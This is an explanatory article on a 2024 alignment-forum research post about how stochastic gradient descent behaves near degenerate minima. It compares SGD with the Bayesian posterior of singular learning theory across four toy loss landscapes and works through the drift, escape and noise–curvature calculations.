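# "Degeneracies are sticky for SGD": how stochastic gradient descent behaves near degenerate minima

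## What the post asked, and the ideas it relies on

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* is a research post about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the family of methods developers use to train nearly all neural networks. Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé published it on 16 June 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems behave as intended. They ran SGD on four artificial problems with one or two adjustable parameters and compared where it ended up with where Bayesian learning would end up according to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. SGD moved toward the same place as Bayesian learning in two problems and got stuck elsewhere in the other two.

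Corlouer did the work during a 2023 summer fellowship and a 2024 affiliateship at the research programme PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). Corlouer's January 2025 CV lists the post under both names and gives Macé's employer as the Center on Long-Term Risk. Corlouer and Macé thank Edmund Lau for suggestions on the experiments and Zach Furman, among others, for comments. Lau and Furman were also lead authors on the paper that defines the post's main measure of degeneracy.

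Researchers already use singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training, but its theorems are about Bayesian learning. In a footnote to *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) say that their measure's role in a model's biases is rigorously established only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it carries over to SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, describe the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling as a long-standing open question.

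The claim in the post's title is that SGD slows down and may stop near a degenerate point, roughly one where the landscape is unusually flat. This does not imply that SGD always finds the most degenerate point available, because a moderately degenerate one may hold it first.

### Loss landscapes and degenerate points

A model has parameters, written w, and a loss that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. The expected loss is the average loss over all the data the world might produce, and the loss landscape is the surface it forms over parameter space. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent. A critical point is a value of w where the gradient is zero, so the landscape is level there. Minima are the critical points that matter most here.

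In practice nobody can compute the expected loss. SGD draws a batch of B examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch and takes a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss. It averages to zero over many batches, but any single batch can move w in a direction that leaves the expected loss unchanged or even increases it.

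The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature at a critical point. A critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, and the directions belonging to that eigenvalue are the degenerate directions. With one parameter, the Hessian is a single number. For the loss w² it equals 2, so the minimum at w = 0 is non-degenerate. For w⁴ it equals 12w², which is zero at w = 0, so the minimum there is degenerate. With two parameters, w₁ and w₂, the loss w₁² has a minimum at every point on the line w₁ = 0. Each minimum has one degenerate direction (along the line) and one non-degenerate direction (across it). The loss w₁⁴ has the same line of minima, but they are fully degenerate because the Hessian is zero in both directions.

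The Hessian cannot rank degenerate points against each other. It is zero at the minimum of both w⁴ and w⁶, although w⁶ is much flatter there. Distinguishing them requires a measure that uses information beyond second derivatives.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues measure degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum and a tolerance ε, and collect all nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε shrinks to zero the volume shrinks too, following the law

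V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the point is more degenerate. When two points have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more volume around it at small tolerances.

For w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, these intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the second is ten times as long as the first. When ε = 0.00000001, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second is a hundred times as long.

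A basin can be wide without having a smaller λ. The loss 0.01w² has a low-loss interval ten times as wide as that of w² at every tolerance, but both losses have λ = 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.01, the interval for 0.01w² is about three times as wide as that for w⁴. The two are equal at a tolerance of 0.0001, and below that the interval for w⁴ is wider.

For a loss of the form w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), with both exponents positive, the coefficient at the origin is

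λ = min(1/(2k₁), 1/(2k₂)),

and m counts how many of the two terms attain the minimum. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, for instance, has λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Corlouer and Macé print the rule as min(1/k₁, 1/k₂), which is twice the correct value. The slip leaves the ranking by λ unchanged, because it doubles every coefficient, but their numbers do not match the exponents in the volume law.

Many losses do not have this product form in their original coordinates. For these, Lau and colleagues describe a general method of changing coordinates until the loss is a product of powers, while tracking how the change distorts volume. If a coordinate u enters the loss as u^(2k) and the volume factor as u^h, it contributes the ratio (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest such ratio. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂² becomes r² in polar coordinates, and the area element carries a factor r, so h = 1, 2k = 2 and λ = 1. Direct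 calculation agrees, since the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε¹.

### Why the Bayesian posterior favours low λ

Bayesian learning starts from a prior distribution over parameters and reweights it by how well each parameter value accounts for the data, which gives a posterior distribution rather than a single value. After n observations, the posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL), where L is the loss, here the average negative log-likelihood of those observations. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose almost all their weight. The total weight near a minimum is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum.

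Substituting 1/n into the volume law gives a weight of about n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Lau and colleagues state the equivalent result for the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of that weight. The free energy equals nL at the minimum, plus λ log n, minus (m − 1) log log n, plus terms that stay bounded. If two minima fit the data equally well, their nL terms cancel, and the weight of the one with the lower λ grows without limit relative to the other's as n increases.

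The gain can be slow. Between minima with λ = 1/4 and λ = 1/2, the ratio of weights grows like n^(1/4), so multiplying the data by ten thousand raises it only tenfold. With limited data, the ranking may even be reversed. When 0.01w² is compared with w⁴, the wide quadratic basin holds more weight until n reaches the order of ten thousand. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for systems with very many parameters, such as neural networks, the error of the large-data formula at realistic amounts of data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

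SGD follows local gradients and never computes a volume. The flatness that gives a degenerate minimum its large volume also shrinks the gradients that move SGD toward the minimum. At w = 0.1, for example, the slope of w² is 0.2, while the slope of w⁴ is 0.004.

### The doubt about a mechanism

In June 2023, a year before the post, Ege Erdil published *My impression of singular learning theory*, a simplified account of the theory for general readers. Erdil treated SGD as a random process that eventually settles into a fixed distribution over parameters, whose density falls exponentially as the loss rises. Physicists use the same model, Langevin dynamics, for a particle that moves downhill while being randomly jostled. If SGD behaves like this, regions with a large volume of low-loss parameters get a large share of the probability, much as they do in the Bayesian posterior.

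A commenter disagreed, accepting that SGD might favour broad basins in general but seeing no mechanism that would draw it to the special points in singular learning theory, where volume is most concentrated. Erdil replied that the exponential weighting already accounts for the geometry of the landscape, and asked what singular learning theory adds.

That reply depends on the Langevin picture, which in its standard form assumes isotropic noise, equally strong in every direction and at every point. Corlouer and Macé note that this assumption tends to fail in deep learning, as do the assumptions of continuous motion and of a locally quadratic loss. Also, a distribution that SGD would eventually reach may be irrelevant to a training run that ends long before then.

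The discussion under Erdil's post included a small test case, a model that predicts w₁w₂x from an input x, with loss w₁²w₂². The minima form a cross along the two axes, and the model predicts zero at every point on it. Everywhere on the cross λ = 1/2, but m is 2 at the centre and 1 elsewhere, so the posterior eventually concentrates at the centre, though only by a logarithmic factor. The commenter who proposed the example took the theory to imply that gradient descent would probably end up at the centre too, but the theory establishes this only for the posterior.

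### The models and their update rule

Corlouer and Macé built their four landscapes from models that predict Q(w)x, where x is a single number and Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs x and targets y are independent standard normal variables, so the true slope is zero and y is pure label noise. Fixing the slope at zero loses no generality, because subtracting any other slope from Q would give the same dynamics.

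The loss on a batch is half the average of (y − Q(w)x)². Its expected value is ½Q(w)² + ½, since x² and y² both average 1 and xy averages 0. The post drops the constant and the factor ½. This doesn't move the minima, but the factor does affect how fast SGD moves. Every point where Q = 0 is a global minimum, and all these points make identical predictions, so they fit any dataset equally well. Only geometry and the prior can distinguish them in the posterior.

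Corlouer and Macé started many SGD runs from random points and compared the distribution of the runs after training with the posterior. The distribution of starting points played the role of the prior.

The update rule follows from differentiating the batch loss:

w ← w − η s ∇Q(w), where s is the batch average of Q(w)x² − xy.

The mean of s is Q(w). Because x² has variance 2, xy has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the variance of s over a batch of B independent examples is (1 + 2Q²)/B.

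The only random quantity in a step is the number s. Every batch moves w along the line of ∇Q, and the choice of examples determines only how far and which way. The noise is therefore far from isotropic, and in two dimensions it has no component at right angles to ∇Q. In real networks, different examples usually produce gradients in different directions, which limits how far the results apply to them.

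Where ∇Q = 0, the step is zero for every batch, so SGD cannot leave. Where Q = 0 but ∇Q is not zero, the steps average to zero but vary from batch to batch, because label noise gives s a variance of 1/B. Without label noise, s would be zero wherever Q is, and SGD would not move from any minimum.

Two one-parameter cases show the difference, using the post's values of η = 0.01 and B = 20. If Q = w, the minimum at w = 0 is non-degenerate, and a typical random step there is about 0.002. If Q = w², the minimum is degenerate, and the step there is zero. Steps are also smaller in the degenerate case as SGD approaches the minimum. At w = 0.1, the average step towards the minimum is 0.00002 for Q = w², fifty times smaller than the 0.001 for Q = w, while the random part of the step is about five times smaller.

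The same rule gives a mechanism for SGD's drift in the cross-shaped test case, where Q = w₁w₂. Each step subtracts ηs·w₂ from w₁ and ηs·w₁ from w₂, which multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²s². On the arms of the cross, s² averages 1/B, so this difference shrinks and SGD drifts along the arm towards the centre, even though the expected loss is constant along it. The drift comes entirely from label noise and is slow. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, halving the distance to the centre takes roughly 280,000 steps.

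## Two landscapes where SGD reaches the most degenerate minimum

### A sharp minimum next to a degenerate one

The first landscape has a single parameter and the loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, which is the square of Q = (w + w₀)(w − w₀)². It has two minima, both with zero loss. The loss is quadratic around −w₀, so λ = 1/2 there, and quartic around +w₀, so λ = 1/4. The barrier between them peaks at w = −w₀/3. Increasing w₀ moves the minima farther apart and makes the quadratic one sharper.

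Corlouer and Macé set w₀ = 1.8 and started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima. Each run took 500 steps with η = 0.01 and B = 20. Two thirds of the starting interval lies on the degenerate side of the barrier, so about a third of the runs began in the sharp basin. Almost all of these crossed into the degenerate basin. The fraction remaining in the sharp basin fell exponentially, as it would if every run had the same chance of escaping at each step.

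The Bayesian posterior also favours +w₀. With a flat prior, the degenerate basin holds roughly 98% of the posterior after 10,000 observations, the number of examples in 500 batches of 20. Corlouer and Macé describe the agreement as qualitative because the two distributions have different shapes at any finite time.

They suggest that escapes begin with a rare batch. Label noise moves a run at −w₀ by about 0.03 in a typical step, and the top of the barrier is 1.2 away, so an ordinary batch cannot move it across. An unusual batch might move the run far enough from the minimum for the gradient to become large, and the next step could then take it over the barrier. If such events are independent, the number of runs left in the basin decays exponentially.

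Corlouer and Macé found that runs escaped only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. Increasing w₀ made escape easier even though it also raised the barrier. Larger batches reduced the escape rate only slightly, which they attribute to the noise shrinking slowly, as 1/√B. This explanation is weak if escape depends on rare kicks, because for roughly Gaussian noise, doubling the batch size approximately squares the probability of a large kick, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

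### Instability as an alternative explanation

A simpler explanation for the thresholds is that the steps are too large for the sharp minimum. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side.

The post is ambiguous about a factor of 2 that affects whether this limit matches the observed thresholds. Its batch loss includes a factor of ½, but its printed gradient is twice the derivative of that loss. The curvature at −w₀ is 32w₀⁴ if the runs used the printed gradient and 16w₀⁴ if they used the printed loss. The table compares the resulting limits with the observations, assuming that each sweep kept the other quantity at its value in the main run.

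| | Smallest w₀ for escape at η = 0.01 | Smallest η for escape at w₀ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 1.6 | about 0.007 |
| Instability limit, printed gradient | 1.58 | 0.006 |
| Instability limit, printed loss | 1.88 | 0.012 |

The printed gradient gives limits close to both observed values, so instability is a plausible cause. This is still an inference, which checking the post's public code could settle. If the runs used the printed loss instead, the main run had ηh = 1.68, below the limit, and noise must have caused the escapes.

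Instability would also account for the weak effect of batch size. In *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) derived the exact learning rate above which the average squared distance from a minimum grows without bound in SGD's linearized dynamics. They showed that smaller batches can only lower this limit, and that with moderate batches it is close to the limit for plain gradient descent. For the sharp minimum here, the same kind of calculation replaces the condition ηh < 2 with approximately ηh < 2/(1 + 2/B), so ηh must stay below about 1.82 for batches of 20 and 1.96 for batches of 100. When they trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, SGD with batches of 32 or more settled at almost the same sharpness as plain gradient descent would.

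A few large excursions can dominate an average squared distance. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) therefore distinguishes stability of this average from Lyapunov stability, which describes how a typical run behaves. A typical run may remain stable slightly above the limit for the average, so escapes need not become common exactly at that limit.

Noise still matters in this account, because just above ηh = 2, noise-free descent settles into a small oscillation around −w₀ and does not cross the barrier. A batch with unusually large inputs temporarily raises the curvature and enlarges the overshoot, which can carry a run across. At the settings of the main run, the printed gradient gives ηh = 3.36, and descent can cross without noise, but only from a narrow range of positions. For example, from w = −1.535 it moves to −2.086 and then to −0.587, just past the top of the barrier at −0.6.

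The idea that SGD leaves minima because they are unstable predates the post. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) reviews an experiment on clothing images with corrupted labels, in which researchers switched from gradient descent to SGD partway through training. The run left the minimum it had been approaching and converged to a different one. The review attributes this to the first minimum being stable for gradient descent but unstable for SGD.

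### Why a slow diffusion over the barrier does not fit

Many theories of escape treat SGD as continuous motion, as the Langevin picture does. In this landscape, SGD cannot cross the barrier continuously, because ∇Q is zero at the top and SGD would get stuck there. It can only get past the top by jumping over it in a finite step.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, developed one of these continuous theories. For the squared-error loss, they approximated the strength of the gradient noise as proportional to the loss itself, and its directions as those of the Hessian at the minimum. The escape rate then depends on the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum. Earlier formulas borrowed from physics used the difference between the two. In one dimension the rate is proportional to

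(L_barrier / L_minimum)^−(B/(ηh) + ½).

The formula correctly predicts the direction of sharpness's effect, since a larger h makes the exponent smaller and escape faster. Its other predictions are far from what Corlouer and Macé observed. The ratio of losses at w₀ = 1.8 is about 49, including the constant contribution of label noise. With the printed gradient, the exponent is about 6.5 and the predicted rate is below one escape per hundred billion steps. The 10,000 runs took five million steps in total. Doubling the batch size would cut the predicted rate by a further factor of about ten billion.

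Mori and colleagues derived the formula for small learning rates and weak noise, and they confirmed its scaling in a linear regression and a small neural network, so the comparison does not refute their theory. It shows that the escapes in the post belong to a different regime, in which the size of individual steps matters.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SGD responds to the learning coefficient. For every value of w₀, the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 and the posterior eventually favours +w₀, but SGD left the sharp minimum only when w₀ was above about 1.6. The ordinary curvature of the sharp minimum does change with w₀. The escaping runs could also have settled in a broad quadratic minimum if it had replaced the quartic one.

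Leaving a sharp minimum also does not guarantee reaching a flat one. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent without noise on matrix factorization, the problem of writing a given matrix as a product of two others. They proved that near the largest step size that permits convergence, tiny changes in the starting point can lead to very different minima, with no simple bias towards flatness. The post's landscape, however, has only two minima, −w₀ and +w₀, so a run that leaves −w₀ and converges to a different minimum must end at +w₀.

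Degeneracy does matter once a run has entered the basin of the degenerate minimum, +w₀, because the noise fades as the run approaches that minimum. At w = 1.7, a distance of 0.1 from +w₀, the random part of a typical step is about 0.0015, nearly twenty times smaller than at −w₀. It shrinks further closer to +w₀, so the run is extremely unlikely to return over the barrier.

### A valley that leads to a more degenerate point

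In the second landscape, SGD reaches lower λ without crossing any barrier. This landscape has two parameters and the loss Q² = (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², where Q = w₁(w₁² + w₂²). The loss is zero on the line w₁ = 0, the floor of a valley. Away from the origin, the loss near this line is approximately w₂⁴w₁². It is quadratic across the valley and constant along its floor, so λ = 1/2.

At the origin both directions are degenerate. In polar coordinates the loss is r⁶ times a function of the angle, and the area element contributes a factor r, so the radius gives the ratio (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. The angular factor gives 1/2 where it vanishes. The coefficient λ at the origin is the smaller ratio, 1/3. The posterior first spreads along the valley and then slowly concentrates at the origin. The weight near the origin relative to that of a distant stretch of valley grows like n^(1/6), so a tenfold increase requires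 a million times as much data.

Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs at random points on the valley floor, where the gradient of the expected loss is zero, so plain gradient descent would never move. SGD zigzagged across the valley and drifted towards the origin.

The drift begins when label noise pushes the run sideways, off the floor. On both sides of the floor, the loss w₂⁴w₁² rises with the size of w₂, so a gradient step moves the run back to the floor and also slightly towards the origin. The sideways pushes cancel on average, but the small movements towards the origin accumulate.

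The update rule gives the size of the effect. Close to the valley floor, one step changes w₁ to

(1 − ηw₂⁴)w₁ − ηw₂²ζ,

where ζ is label noise with variance 1/B. The first term shrinks w₁ and the second keeps disturbing it. The two balance when the average of w₁² is η/(2B), whatever the value of w₂. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, the run typically stays about 0.016 from the floor.

The average change in w₂ over the same step is −2ηw₁²w₂³. Substituting η/(2B) for w₁² gives a drift of

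−(η²/B)w₂³ per step.

With the same settings, 1/w₂² increases by 0.00001 per step. Moving from w₂ = 1 to w₂ = 0.5 raises 1/w₂² from 1 to 4, which takes about 300,000 steps. Halving w₂ again takes about 1.2 million, because the sideways curvature that produces the drift shrinks in proportion to w₂⁴. This matches the post's observation that runs slow down substantially as they approach the origin. If the code used the printed gradient, which has an extra factor of 2, each step count is a quarter as large.

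Some of the post's plots show runs with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with small batches, momentum affects stability roughly the way raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − β) would. If the same substitution holds for the drift, the common choice β = 0.9 would multiply the effective learning rate by ten and the drift by a hundred, and the first halving would take about 3,000 steps.

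### The drift follows curvature

This drift is an example of an effect that Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analysed in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. They studied SGD near a connected set of minima in the limit of a small learning rate η. They proved that when the covariance of the gradient noise is a constant c times the Hessian, as with label noise, SGD moves along the set in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). Its velocity is −c/4 times the gradient of the trace along the set, with time measured in units of η⁻² steps.

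In the valley the trace is w₂⁴ and c is 1/B. The theorem therefore gives −w₂³/B per η⁻² steps, or −(η²/B)w₂³ per step, which is the drift calculated above. The movement is slow because it takes on the order of η⁻² steps, so halving the learning rate makes it take four times as many.

Whether SGD moves along a set of minima depends on the kind of noise. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compared several sources of randomness near a set of zero-loss minima. Label noise produced slow movement along the set, but the noise from choosing batches produced none in the limits they studied. They concluded that SGD needs additional noise for this kind of regularization. In the post's models too, SGD without label noise stops at any minimum it reaches.

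For isotropic noise of unit strength, Li and colleagues' formula gives an average drift of −2/w₂ in this valley, plus random motion along it. This drift grows without limit near the origin, while the drift from label noise fades to zero. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, also found that isotropic noise pulls a process more strongly as it approaches points of lower λ, but left open the case where the noise covariance equals the Hessian. A Langevin model would therefore predict the right direction for SGD in this valley but greatly overestimate its speed near the origin.

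Curvature moves SGD along the valley, and in this landscape it happens to fall towards the point with the lowest λ. The coefficient λ cannot cause the movement, because it is 1/2 at every point of the valley except the origin. If Q were instead w₁(1 + w₂²), every point on the line w₁ = 0 would have λ = 1/2, but the curvature would be smallest at w₂ = 0. SGD would drift towards that point, while the posterior under a flat prior would stay spread along the line in proportion to 1/(1 + w₂²), however much data arrived.

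### How far SGD and the posterior agree in the valley

After 5,000 steps, the distribution of the runs still differed visibly from the posterior. According to the drift formula, a run without momentum that starts at w₂ = 1 has only reached about 0.98 by then, so the distribution mostly reflects where the runs started.

Corlouer and Macé conjecture that both distributions eventually concentrate entirely at the origin. One argument for this is that ∇Q is zero only at the origin, so label noise keeps SGD moving everywhere else in the valley. This does not prove convergence, because the theorem of Li and colleagues requires the Hessian to have the same number of non-zero eigenvalues along the whole set of minima, but that number drops from one to zero at the origin. The drift calculation also fails near the origin, where w₂ is no longer large compared with the sideways fluctuations of about 0.016.

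Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer partial support from a different model, in which SGD spreads like a fluid through a porous material. They conclude that the local steady state of SGD, if one exists, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior, which weights the data more or less strongly than usual, with an adjustment for how accessible each region is. Even if the conjecture holds, agreement in the limit would be a poor guide to a run of ordinary length. At η = 0.01 and B = 20, SGD would take about ten million steps to move from w₂ = 1 to w₂ = 0.1.

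## Two landscapes where SGD gets stuck

### A barrier between two degenerate minima

The third landscape again has one parameter and minima at −w₀ and +w₀, but here both are degenerate. The loss is (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, the square of Q = (w − w₀)³(w + w₀)². The loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from −w₀ and as the sixth power of the distance from +w₀, so λ is 1/4 at −w₀ and 1/6 at +w₀. The posterior therefore eventually favours +w₀.

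Corlouer and Macé found that no run starting in the basin of −w₀ crossed to +w₀ during the simulations, with or without momentum. More runs finished at +w₀ than at −w₀ only because more started in the basin of +w₀. The barrier peaks at w = −w₀/5, so 60% of the interval between the minima lies on the +w₀ side.

The curvature is zero at both minima, so a large learning rate doesn't destabilise them as it can a sharp minimum. A large step can still overshoot from farther out. Close to −w₀, the curvature is proportional to the square of the distance δ from the minimum, so every learning rate η leaves a neighbourhood in which descent is stable, whose width shrinks only as 1/√η.

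The noise is also too weak to push a run out. Near −w₀, the slope of Q is proportional to the distance δ from −w₀, so label noise changes δ by a random percentage of its current value. With w₀ = 1, η = 0.01 and B = 20, a typical random step changes δ by about 3.6%. The top of the barrier is 0.8 from −w₀. To reach it from δ = 0.01, a run would need well over a hundred such steps in a row in the same direction, even with no gradient opposing them. Corlouer and Macé accept that a long enough sequence could carry a run across, but they never observed one.

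Isotropic noise does not fade near a minimum, so it would eventually carry a process over the barrier. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, derived the mean crossing time for Langevin dynamics between degenerate minima when the noise is weak. They worked with periodic parameters and an ordinary, non-degenerate barrier top. For one parameter and m = 1, the time is proportional to

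e^(h/T) T^(λ − 1/2),

where h is the height of the barrier and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. The exponential factor is the same for both minima of the third landscape. The other factor is T^(−1/4) for −w₀ and T^(−1/3) for +w₀, so leaving the more degenerate minimum takes longer by a factor that grows as T^(−1/12). Wang and Zhu note that extending the formula to SGD would require control of its state-dependent noise.

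With T = 1/n, that factor is n^(1/12), and the posterior odds of +w₀ grow at the same rate, so a tenfold increase takes a trillion times as much data. With w₀ = 1 and a flat prior, the basin of +w₀ holds about 79% of the posterior after 10,000 observations and reaches 99% only when n is around 10²¹. If SGD runs started uniformly between the minima and stayed in their basins, 60% would finish at +w₀. The two shares are not far apart at realistic amounts of data, although only the posterior share keeps rising as n grows.

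### How much degeneracy slows descent

Corlouer and Macé also report that SGD converges more slowly to more degenerate points, including when there is no barrier. If Q = δ^k and there is no noise, each step reduces δ by ηkδ^(2k−1). The table gives the resulting step counts for η = 0.01.

| k | Loss Q² | λ | Steps from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.01 | Steps from δ = 1 until Q² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
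| 1 | δ² | 1/2 | 230 | 460 |
| 2 | δ⁴ | 1/4 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | δ⁶ | 1/6 | 830 million | 3,900 |

The last column shows that the loss falls fairly quickly even for k = 3. The very long delays are in the position of w, which keeps moving slowly towards the minimum long after the loss has become negligible. Label noise speeds this up somewhat, because random percentage changes shrink δ on balance. For k = 2, a typical run with B = 20 would reduce δ from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 90,000 steps.

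In *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved the general law that, for noise-free descent in the limit of small steps, the time needed to reach a distance δ grows as δ^(−(2k−2)) in the notation used here. They also proved that momentum does not change this exponent, because the gradient fades too quickly to sustain the accumulated velocity.

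The slowdown depends on using a fixed learning rate. In *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024) combined many short gradient steps with occasional long ones. With their method, the distance to the minimum shrinks nearly exponentially for smooth losses with fourth-order growth.

Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so its steps do not shrink as fast as the gradient does. Bai and colleagues proved that, without noise and for suitable settings, Adam converges exponentially near these degenerate minima. At one setting they tested, their formula implies that Adam takes about 130 steps to get from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.01 for k = 2, and about 250 for k = 3.

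Their theorem does not cover label noise, but by the same mechanism Adam could behave differently from SGD in the post's models. Every batch gradient in those models is a random number s times ∇Q. Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, which would largely cancel the shrinking factor ∇Q, so it might keep moving where SGD has almost stopped.

### A valley with a fully degenerate floor

The fourth landscape has no barrier. Its loss is (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the square of Q = w₁²(w₁² + w₂²). As in the second landscape, the loss is zero along the line w₁ = 0, which runs through the origin. Away from the origin, the loss near this line is approximately w₂⁴w₁⁴. This is now quartic in w₁, so every point on the line is fully degenerate.

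Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs at random points on the line and trained them for 5,000 steps with η = 0.01 and B = 20. The runs stayed spread along the line and did not concentrate at the origin. This outcome follows directly from the update rule. The gradient of Q is

∇Q = (4w₁³ + 2w₁w₂², 2w₁²w₂),

which is zero wherever w₁ = 0, so no batch can move a run that starts on the line.

Runs that start elsewhere are a better test. Corlouer and Macé plotted some of these runs, which used momentum. The runs approached the line and then appeared to get stuck. Their distance from the origin stayed constant.

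A short calculation for SGD without momentum shows where such a run stops. Every step is along ∇Q, so when the steps are small, the run follows a curve that points along ∇Q everywhere. On any such curve, the quantity (w₁² + w₂²)/w₂⁴ is constant. A run that starts at (a, b) therefore meets the line at a distance

b²/√(a² + b²)

from the origin. From (0.3, 1), for example, it ends about 0.96 from the origin. The final approach is slow, and after 5,000 steps without noise the run is still about 0.07 away from the line.

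Noise barely changes where the run stops, because each batch pushes it forwards or backwards along nearly the same curve. The finite size of the steps causes a slight drift towards the origin, but this drift is proportional to w₁² and vanishes as the run nears the line. Starting from (0.3, 1) with η = 0.01 and B = 20, it moves the stopping point by about 0.001. In the second landscape, the drift continues on the valley floor.

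Corlouer and Macé think runs slightly off the line are unlikely to reach the origin in practice, but they don't rule it out. The calculation supports this view, because in a typical run the drift fades long before it has moved the run any appreciable distance.

### Why the noise vanishes in degenerate directions

The post explains both results through a relation between the gradient noise and the Hessian. The batch gradient is s∇Q, and s has variance (1 + 2Q²)/B. The covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which gives its variance in every direction, is therefore

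Σ = ((1 + 2Q²)/B) ∇Q∇Qᵀ.

The expected loss is ½Q² + ½, and its Hessian is

H = ∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q,

where ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives of Q. At a global minimum Q is zero, so the last term disappears and Σ = H/B. The variance of the noise along a unit vector u is then uᵀHu/B, which is zero if u is a degenerate direction.

Mori and colleagues had already described SGD as "frozen along the flat directions". They approximate the noise covariance as (2L/B)H, where L is the current loss. In the post's models, label noise makes L equal to ½ at a global minimum, so their formula also gives H/B there.

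A single SGD step from a minimum cannot move along a degenerate direction, but a whole run can. In the second landscape, w₂ is a degenerate direction all along the valley, yet SGD drifts along it with the help of noise in w₁. Corlouer and Macé's conclusion that SGD cannot move along degenerate directions is therefore too strong for whole runs. A run is permanently stuck only where ∇Q is zero.

The relation Σ = H/B is exact only at the minimum itself. For Q = δ^k in one dimension, the ratio of BΣ to H close to the minimum is

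k/(2k − 1),

which equals 1 for k = 1, 2/3 for k = 2 and 3/5 for k = 3. The noise variance and the curvature still shrink at the same rate, as δ^(2k−2), so the explanation survives with a different constant. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) gives the same exponent for a broader class of statistical models. It concerns the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the gradient of the log-likelihood varies between observations.

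In two dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ and the Hessian H are not even proportional near a degenerate minimum, although the post's appendix treats them as if they were. Close to (0, 1) in the fourth landscape, the diagonal entries of BΣ are about 2/3 of those of H, and the off-diagonal entries are about 1/2 of those of H. The Hessian there also has a slightly negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have.

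The relation fails completely at some critical points where Q is not zero. At the top of the barrier in the third landscape, as in the first, ∇Q and the noise are zero but the curvature is not. In these models, a zero of ∇Q holds SGD in place, and ∇Q is always zero at a degenerate minimum with one parameter.

For other models, the usual argument for a link between noise and curvature relies on a statistical identity, which *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) states for negative log-likelihood losses. If the targets follow the model's own predicted distribution, the covariance of single-example gradients equals the average Hessian. SGD noise should therefore be proportional to the Hessian once the model closely matches the data distribution.

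Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that trained networks usually violate this condition. Each training example has a fixed label, so to satisfy the condition a classifier would have to assign probability 1 to every correct label, which a standard classifier with finite weights cannot do. They measured fully connected layers and found that the noise variance grows roughly as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and larger for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also proved that the exponent lies between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds.

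An exponent above 1 would strengthen the effect. If it were 2, a direction with a tenth of the curvature would have a hundredth of the noise variance. The measurements therefore support the claim that noise is weak in flat directions, but they contradict the claim that its variance is exactly proportional to curvature.

Corlouer returned to the question with Semler and other colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, a study of networks that multiply their input by several weight matrices in succession. They restate the post's finding and add that the slowing does not occur under Langevin dynamics. They also derive the exact noise covariance for these networks, which has two parts, one from the remaining prediction error and one from label noise. Both parts contain the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output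 with respect to its weights, which plays the role of ∇Q.

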